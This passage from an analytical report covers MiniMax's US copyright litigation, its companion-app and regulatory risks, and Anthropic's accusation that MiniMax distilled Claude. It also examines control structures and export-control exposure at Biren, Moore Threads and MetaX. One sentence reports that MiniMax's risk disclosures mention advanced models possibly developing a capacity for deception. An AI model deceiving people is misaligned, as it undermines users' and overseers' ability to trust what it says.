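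MiniMax could afford to pay US$75 million, which is nearly all of its 2025 revenue of US$79.0 million but only 7% of the US$1.05 billion it held in cash and short-term investments at the end of the year. An injunction might do more damage, because Hailuo is one of its main consumer products. MiniMax's annual report nevertheless recorded no material contingent liabilities at the end of 2025. This suggests that management thought a large payout unlikely, which is a more optimistic view than the one in the risk section.

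#### The May 2026 ruling

The two operating companies in the case are Shanghai Xiyu Jizhi Technology and Singapore-based Nanonoble. The judge's order, as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss of Shanghai Xiyu Jizki Tech* (2026), describes MiniMax as a division or subsidiary of the Shanghai company. In fact, the Shanghai company is a wholly owned subsidiary of the listed parent, according to *Definitions*, the glossary of the information pack. The defence argued that "MiniMax" was a brand name, not a legal entity, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Disney v MiniMax Motions Dismiss 2026* (2026). A wiki is a weak source for a legal argument, but the confusion over names makes this one plausible.

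The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case on three grounds, and on 22 May 2026 Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. rejected all of them.

1. They said American courts had no jurisdiction over them. The judge considered their contacts with the United States as a whole and found that an application to register MINIMAX as an American trademark was enough at this stage.
2. They said the studios had not shown that they owned copyright in the characters, as distinct from the films. The judge replied that copyright also covers sufficiently distinctive characters, and that the complaint identified dozens.
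3. They said the infringement claims were inadequate. The judge relied on sample pictures that the studios' lawyers had generated with Hailuo, and on the allegations about training and advertising.

The judge wrote that the studios "plausibly allege" intentional infringement on a wide scale, as quoted in MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) quotes him as writing that the defendants' arguments "miss the forest". At this stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, and he has not found that MiniMax infringed anything.

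The advertisements may turn out to be the most damaging evidence. In March 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed secondary liability for internet providers. Midjourney, an American image generator that the same studios are suing, has cited that decision to try to narrow their case. The studios reply that the decision still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Judge Blumenfeld let the secondary claim against MiniMax proceed on that kind of theory, because the company had allegedly used the characters to attract customers.

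If the studios win, they may have trouble collecting damages. MiniMax warned investors that China has no treaties with most countries on enforcing each other's court judgments. An order that stopped Hailuo from operating in the United States would be easier to enforce, because the app depends on American app stores.

### Talkie, Xingye and the risks of selling abroad

MiniMax earned 73% of its 2025 revenue outside mainland China, up from 70% the year before. It therefore depends on foreign regulators and on Apple and Google, which can block an app without going to court.

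In December 2024 Apple removed Talkie from its App Store in some countries for about two months, and average daily downloads fell by about 16,800. MiniMax told investors that Apple gave no reason and that, to its knowledge, the app was neither faulty nor illegal. It also said that it changed some of Talkie's features during those two months to improve "risk management", and that the updated version then returned to the store. These changes suggest that MiniMax could at least guess what Apple objected to.

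Companion apps also pose a psychological risk that video generators mostly do not. MiniMax warned that users, especially minors, could become emotionally dependent on its products, or that the products could be blamed for self-harm or suicide. It noted that users' families and others had already sued other AI companies over such harm. People tell these apps intimate things, so a leak could be unusually harmful, and MiniMax has no insurance against cybersecurity incidents. Its risk section also covers the possibility that advanced models might unexpectedly develop a capacity for deception.

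China's internet regulator turned to companion apps just before the listing. On 27 December 2025 it published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. Under the draft, providers would have to:

- remind users that they are talking to a machine, and prompt them to take a break after two hours of continuous use
- watch for signs of dependence and intervene
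- have a person take over the conversation if a user talks of suicide
- obtain a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor

These duties go beyond the filing and labelling rules for chatbots generally, and they bear directly on Xingye, the version for the Chinese market. They also conflict with the commercial interests of such apps, which do better the longer people use them. The draft appeared twelve days after the cut-off date for facts in MiniMax's information pack.

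### The distillation accusation

In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused MiniMax and two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of using fraudulent accounts for distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax.

Distillation is a common technique and is not in itself illegal, but Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude's outputs to build competing models. MiniMax told investors in the information pack that it had developed its AI products without directly using material American software or technology. If Anthropic is right about the scale of the distillation, that statement is hard to defend, unless the outputs of an American model do not count as American technology.

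## Biren, Moore Threads and MetaX: founders, investors and US export controls

Biren, Moore Threads and MetaX design processors and pay other companies to make them. All three depend on factories, software and memory that US export rules can restrict. They also recruited heavily from Nvidia and AMD, the American companies that lead the market. None has shares with extra votes, as MiniMax does, so their founders rely on ordinary votes, partnerships and agreements with other shareholders.

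### Biren

Zhang Wen founded Biren in Shanghai in 2019. He had been president of SenseTime, where three of MiniMax's executive directors also worked. He was a manager rather than a chip engineer, so he had to bring in people who could design a processor. One co-founder, Jiao Guofang, had worked on graphics chips at Qualcomm, and another, Xu Lingjie, had worked at Nvidia, AMD and Alibaba. Both left before Biren listed. Zhang also hired Hong Zhou from Huawei as chief technology officer and Li Xinrong from AMD as co-chief executive.

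State-linked investors, including funds of the Guangdong and Shanghai governments, provided most of Biren's funding round of about RMB1.5 billion in 2025. Biren had a nine-member board in June 2026, so a majority takes five seats. Unlike Yan Junjie at MiniMax, Zhang cannot fill those seats with a small stake unless other shareholders vote with him, because each Biren share carries one vote in electing directors.

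### Moore Threads: an actual controller but no controlling shareholder

Zhang Jianzhong was Nvidia's general manager for China before he set up Moore Threads in Beijing in June 2020. Three of his senior colleagues, Zhou Yuan, Zhang Yubo and Wang Dong, also came from Nvidia.

Before the offering he directly held 11.06% of the shares but controlled 36.36%, according to the listing opinion by the company's law firm, Jingtian & Gongcheng's *法律意见书* (2025). He got the other 25.3 points in two ways:

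- Two partnerships, Nanjing Shen'ao and Hangzhou Hua'ao, signed an agreement to act in concert with him.
- He is the managing partner of three employee shareholding platforms, Hangzhou Hua'ao, Hangzhou Zhong'ao and Hangzhou Jing'ao, and so directs their votes.

Hua'ao appears in both lists, so he controls its shares in two separate ways. Nearly 70% of his votes come from shares registered to someone else.

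The lawyers concluded that Moore Threads had an actual controller, Zhang, but no controlling shareholder, because no single shareholder held 30% or more.

Moore Threads sold about 70 million new shares in its offering, which cut Zhang's direct stake to about 9.4% and the votes he controls to about 30.9%. In 2026 it planned a second listing in Hong Kong. If it issues new shares there equal to little more than 3% of its enlarged capital, and Zhang's group buys none, he will fall below Hong Kong's 30% threshold for a controlling shareholder. He could still count as the actual controller in Shanghai.

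When the lawyers wrote their opinion, Moore Threads had 86 shareholders, and Zhang was the only individual among them. One small investor, Haisong Capital, was in arbitration with another, and a court had frozen its 0.54% stake. The lawyers reasonably saw this as no threat to control of the company. The institutions had recently invested heavily, and the company's accounts, audited by Ernst & Young, record RMB5.2 billion of new share capital in 2024, about twelve times that year's revenue. The state-linked investors include a fund of China Mobile, the state-owned telephone company.

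The board has committees for strategy and audit, and a third that handles both nominations and pay.

### MetaX: Chen Weiliang and his colleagues from AMD

Chen Weiliang is chairman and general manager of MetaX, which was established on 14 September 2020, the month after he left AMD. He had spent more than thirteen years at AMD's Shanghai subsidiary, where he became a senior director, and had earlier worked at three other chip and video companies in the city. The June 2025 draft prospectus lists his education as a master's degree, while MetaX's listing announcement, *上市公告书* (2025), lists a doctorate.

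His two co-founders, Peng Li and Yang Jian, also came from AMD Shanghai, where both were fellows (a senior engineering rank), according to a 2025 broker's note, 华金证券's *沐曦股份（688802.SH）新股覆盖研究*. Both are now directors and deputy general managers, and each held an indirect 1.06% stake before the offering.

#### Control with a fifth of the votes

| Holder | Before the offering | After |
|---|---|---|
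| Shanghai Jiaomai, a partnership Chen runs | 13.30% | 11.96% |
| Chen directly | 5.59% | 5.03% |
| Shanghai Xiji, an employee platform Chen runs | 4.05% | 3.64% |
| Total votes Chen controls | 22.94% | 20.6% |

MetaX named Jiaomai as its controlling shareholder and Chen as its actual controller. It reasoned that Jiaomai acts in concert with Chen and Xiji, that their combined stake is much larger than anyone else's, and that Chen can nominate more than half of the non-independent directors. Moore Threads named no controlling shareholder, although its founder controlled far more votes. The label therefore depends partly on whether a company counts its largest shareholder alone or together with those acting in concert with it, so it is a poor guide to which founder is more secure.

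Chen is the less secure of the two. Nominating directors does not elect them, and with 20.6% of the votes he can win a simple majority alone only if fewer than about 41% of the shares vote. Five groups of investors together held 24.3% before the offering, slightly more than he did:

- Ge Weidong, a private investor, and his company Chaos Investment (7.48%)
- funds of the venture capital firm Matrix Partners China (5.13%)
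- funds of Heli Capital (4.84%)
- funds of Sequoia's former Chinese arm (4.19%)
- a fund of Shanghai's Pudong district (2.68%)

All five promised in writing not to seek control. MetaX's draft prospectus, *招股说明书（申报稿）* (2025), still lists the stability of Chen's control as a risk and confirms that the company has no special voting shares.

#### Who is inside the partnerships

Jiaomai and Xiji hold shares for staff through 38 smaller partnerships, and Chen is managing partner of every one. Chen's economic interest in MetaX was 15.73% before the offering, so about a third of the votes he controlled came from shares in which other people held the economic interest.

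Until 2025 much of this was recorded only in private contracts. Chen Weiliang and a colleague, Chen Yang, held shares in their own names for 730 employees who had received them through Xiji. Chen Weiliang also held shares for two outside investors, who had paid him RMB3.6 million and RMB4.8 million in 2020. Each investor's stake equals about 970,000 of today's shares, worth roughly RMB100 million at the offer price. MetaX moved all these people into registered partnerships before it applied to list, because a STAR Market applicant must show clear ownership of its shares. Some of Jiaomai's votes therefore come from investors and consultants rather than staff, though Chen Weiliang casts them all.

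#### The board

At least five directors work for MetaX: Chen, Peng, Yang, the engineer Wang Shuang and Chen Yang, who joined in October 2025 as the employees' representative. The June 2025 draft also names two directors who work for investors. Yu Bowen is deputy general manager of Pudong Venture Capital, the district government's investment company, and Pan Jiangting is legal director at Heli. Yu still sat on the strategy committee a year later.

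In June 2026 MetaX, known in Shanghai as 沐曦股份 (2026), nominated Gao Bo as an independent director. He would replace Liu Xinrui on the audit, nomination and pay committees if he passed the exchange's check and shareholders approved him. Gao has worked in wine trading, investment and administration, most recently at research centres in Hong Kong. The other independents on the committees are Li Shuhua, who chairs the audit committee, and Zhu Qin. Chen sits on the nomination and pay committees, but independents hold two of the three seats on each.

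#### State money

MetaX's draft prospectus counts only one state-owned shareholder, the China Structural Reform Fund, with 1.96%. That is the count under the legal definition, which requires a special mark on the fund's share account. Because MetaX published its full shareholder list, however, it is possible to look for others:

| Investor | Government or state company behind it | Before the offering | After |
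|---|---|---|---|
| Pudong Leading Area fund | Pudong district, Shanghai | 2.68% | 2.41% |
| China Structural Reform Fund | Central state-owned enterprises | 1.96% | 1.76% |
| China Internet Investment Fund | The internet regulator and the finance ministry | 1.09% | 0.98% |
| China Life technology fund | China Life, a state-owned insurer | 0.95% | 0.85% |
| Xiangjiang New Area fund | A development zone in Hunan | 0.72% | 0.65% |
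| Shanghai state-enterprise reform fund | Shanghai state-owned companies | 0.71% | 0.64% |
| Henan Ketou fund | Henan province | 0.55% | 0.50% |
| Total | | 8.66% | 7.79% |

The Pudong fund is the clearest example of state money that the legal definition misses. Pudong Venture Capital, which also invested in Zhipu, owns 99.98% of the fund and has an executive on MetaX's board. The total is also too low because it leaves out public money invested through private funds. For example, the national social security fund supplied RMB2 billion, or 27% of the capital, to one of the Matrix funds.

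More state investors bought shares in the offering, including the National AI Industry Investment Fund and China Telecom's investment arm. The strategic investors, including Meituan and a company linked to JD.com, received 7.6 million shares in total, or 1.9% of the company. Most of them can sell their shares from 17 December 2026.

Two cities, Yinchuan and Mianyang, used contracts to influence where MetaX expanded, which stakes of about 1% would not have let them do. In February 2024 the management committee of a development zone in Yinchuan, in the Ningxia region, signed a contract with MetaX. The committee was the main source of money for a fund that had invested in MetaX through one of MetaX's shareholders. MetaX agreed to open a subsidiary in the zone and to meet targets, including one for the total tax it would pay there. If it missed them, it would have to buy back the fund's entire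 investment. A fund in Mianyang, in Sichuan, obtained similar terms. The buy-back duties ended before the listing, but MetaX still had subsidiaries in both Ningxia and Mianyang, according to its draft prospectus.

### How US rules reach a chip designer

A chip designer needs other companies for design software, manufacturing and packaging. It draws the circuits with electronic design automation (EDA) software and usually licenses some ready-made circuit blocks. It sends the finished design to a foundry, which makes chips for other companies. A packaging company then joins the processor to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed it data fast enough for AI work.

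The Entity List can cut a company off from all three, but on its own it would not ordinarily cover a wafer made in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule extends US rules to foreign-made products that are the direct result of certain American technology or software, or that come from a factory whose essential equipment is the direct result of such technology or software. Nearly all advanced foundries use American machines, so the rule covers nearly all advanced chips.

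The Commerce Department applies several versions of the rule, and two of them matter here:

1. One version covers companies that have a particular footnote beside their name on the Entity List. A foreign foundry needs a US licence to make chips for them, even chips too slow to be restricted otherwise.
2. Another covers powerful AI chips for any customer in China, whether or not the customer is on the list. It dates from October 2022, and the department tightened the performance limits a year later.

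| Input | Main suppliers | Company on the Entity List | Other Chinese chip designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Cadence and Synopsys (US), Siemens | Needs a licence | Mostly available, except tools for the most advanced chips |
| Advanced manufacturing | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea) | Needs a licence | Needs a licence if the chip is powerful enough |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Needs a licence | Restricted since December 2024 |

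Biren was the first of the three companies affected by the second version of the rule. In October 2022 TSMC, which made Biren's chips, reportedly suspended production for Biren to ensure its own compliance with the new limits. The Commerce Department put Biren and Moore Threads on the Entity List, with the footnote, on 17 October 2023. MetaX reported no such entry in its listing documents.

### What the companies disclosed

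CITIC Securities wrote that the Entity List placed certain limits on Moore Threads' purchases of American materials and its use of circuit designs and development tools that contain American technology. It said the company had adjusted its supply chain and that changing suppliers might bring extra costs, but it named no suppliers and gave no estimate of those costs. Jingtian & Gongcheng named the company's mainland subsidiaries in its opinion but called the three overseas ones only A, B and C. Withholding these details may protect suppliers from American attention, but it prevents investors from judging how well the new supply chain works.

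MetaX was not on the Entity List, but it was blunter, telling investors that US policy was already restricting its access to advanced foundries and to HBM. It added that some suppliers had no close rivals and that Chinese replacements of the same quality would be hard to find quickly. This is what one would expect from the second version of the rule, under which a company can lose access to a foundry because of what its chip can do, even if the company is not on the Entity List.

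MetaX also gave more detail about its replacement chips. It was developing two new series, the C600 and C700, for a Chinese supply chain. But the C500 series, which they were meant to replace, still brought in 98% of its main business revenue in the first quarter of 2025. If the new chips were delayed, MetaX would depend on whatever supplies of the C500 it could still get.

The accounts of both companies show what they did to secure supplies. They paid early:

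| Prepayments | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | Latest before listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | RMB76m | RMB567m | RMB1,135m (June 2025) |
| MetaX | RMB331m | RMB890m | RMB1,107m (March 2025) |

MetaX's prepayments in March 2025 were about one and a half times its revenue for the whole of 2024. The company said it had paid in advance for wafers and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), partly because of the international situation, and had built up strategic stocks in 2024. Its operations used RMB2.1 billion of cash in 2024. Paying in advance helps protect MetaX against export controls, but it could lose both the chips and the money if a supplier fails to deliver.

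### The warnings against the results

Moore Threads' revenue more than tripled in 2024, its first full year on the Entity List, whereas CITIC's worst case had been a steep fall. Revenue in the first half of 2025 alone was 60% higher than in all of 2024. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct product costs, rose from 26% in 2023 to 69% in the first half of 2025. Biren's revenue also grew in its first full year on the list, from about RMB62 million to about RMB337 million.

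The most likely explanation is that export controls also limit the competition. The performance limits that keep Chinese designers out of foreign foundries have also kept Nvidia's best chips out of China. Chinese customers who cannot rely on American supplies therefore have a reason to buy from local companies. CITIC made this argument in its letter's section on the company's prospects, and MetaX said the rivalry between the US and China had helped Chinese chips make progress. The risk sections describe the damage to supply but mostly omit the increased demand for local chips.

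MetaX also reported strong sales growth in its first annual results as a listed company, released in March 2026. Revenue rose 121% to RMB1.64 billion in 2025, and the net loss narrowed to RMB789 million from RMB1.41 billion (沐曦股份, 2026). Before the offering, management had forecast revenue growth of 102% to 166% and a loss 46% to 63% smaller than in 2024, according to 华金证券. Revenue growth was within the forecast range, but the loss shrank by 44%, slightly less than forecast. Excluding one-off items, it shrank by 21%.

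These figures rule out an immediate collapse, but they are weaker evidence that the supply problem is solved, because a company can keep selling chips for some time from inventory it bought earlier. Moore Threads' inventory fell by 21% in the first half of 2025 while its prepayments doubled, which suggests that it was paying for supplies faster than they arrived. MetaX began 2025 with inventory it had built up in 2024, so its 2025 sales are weak evidence that Chinese factories can make the C600 in quantity.
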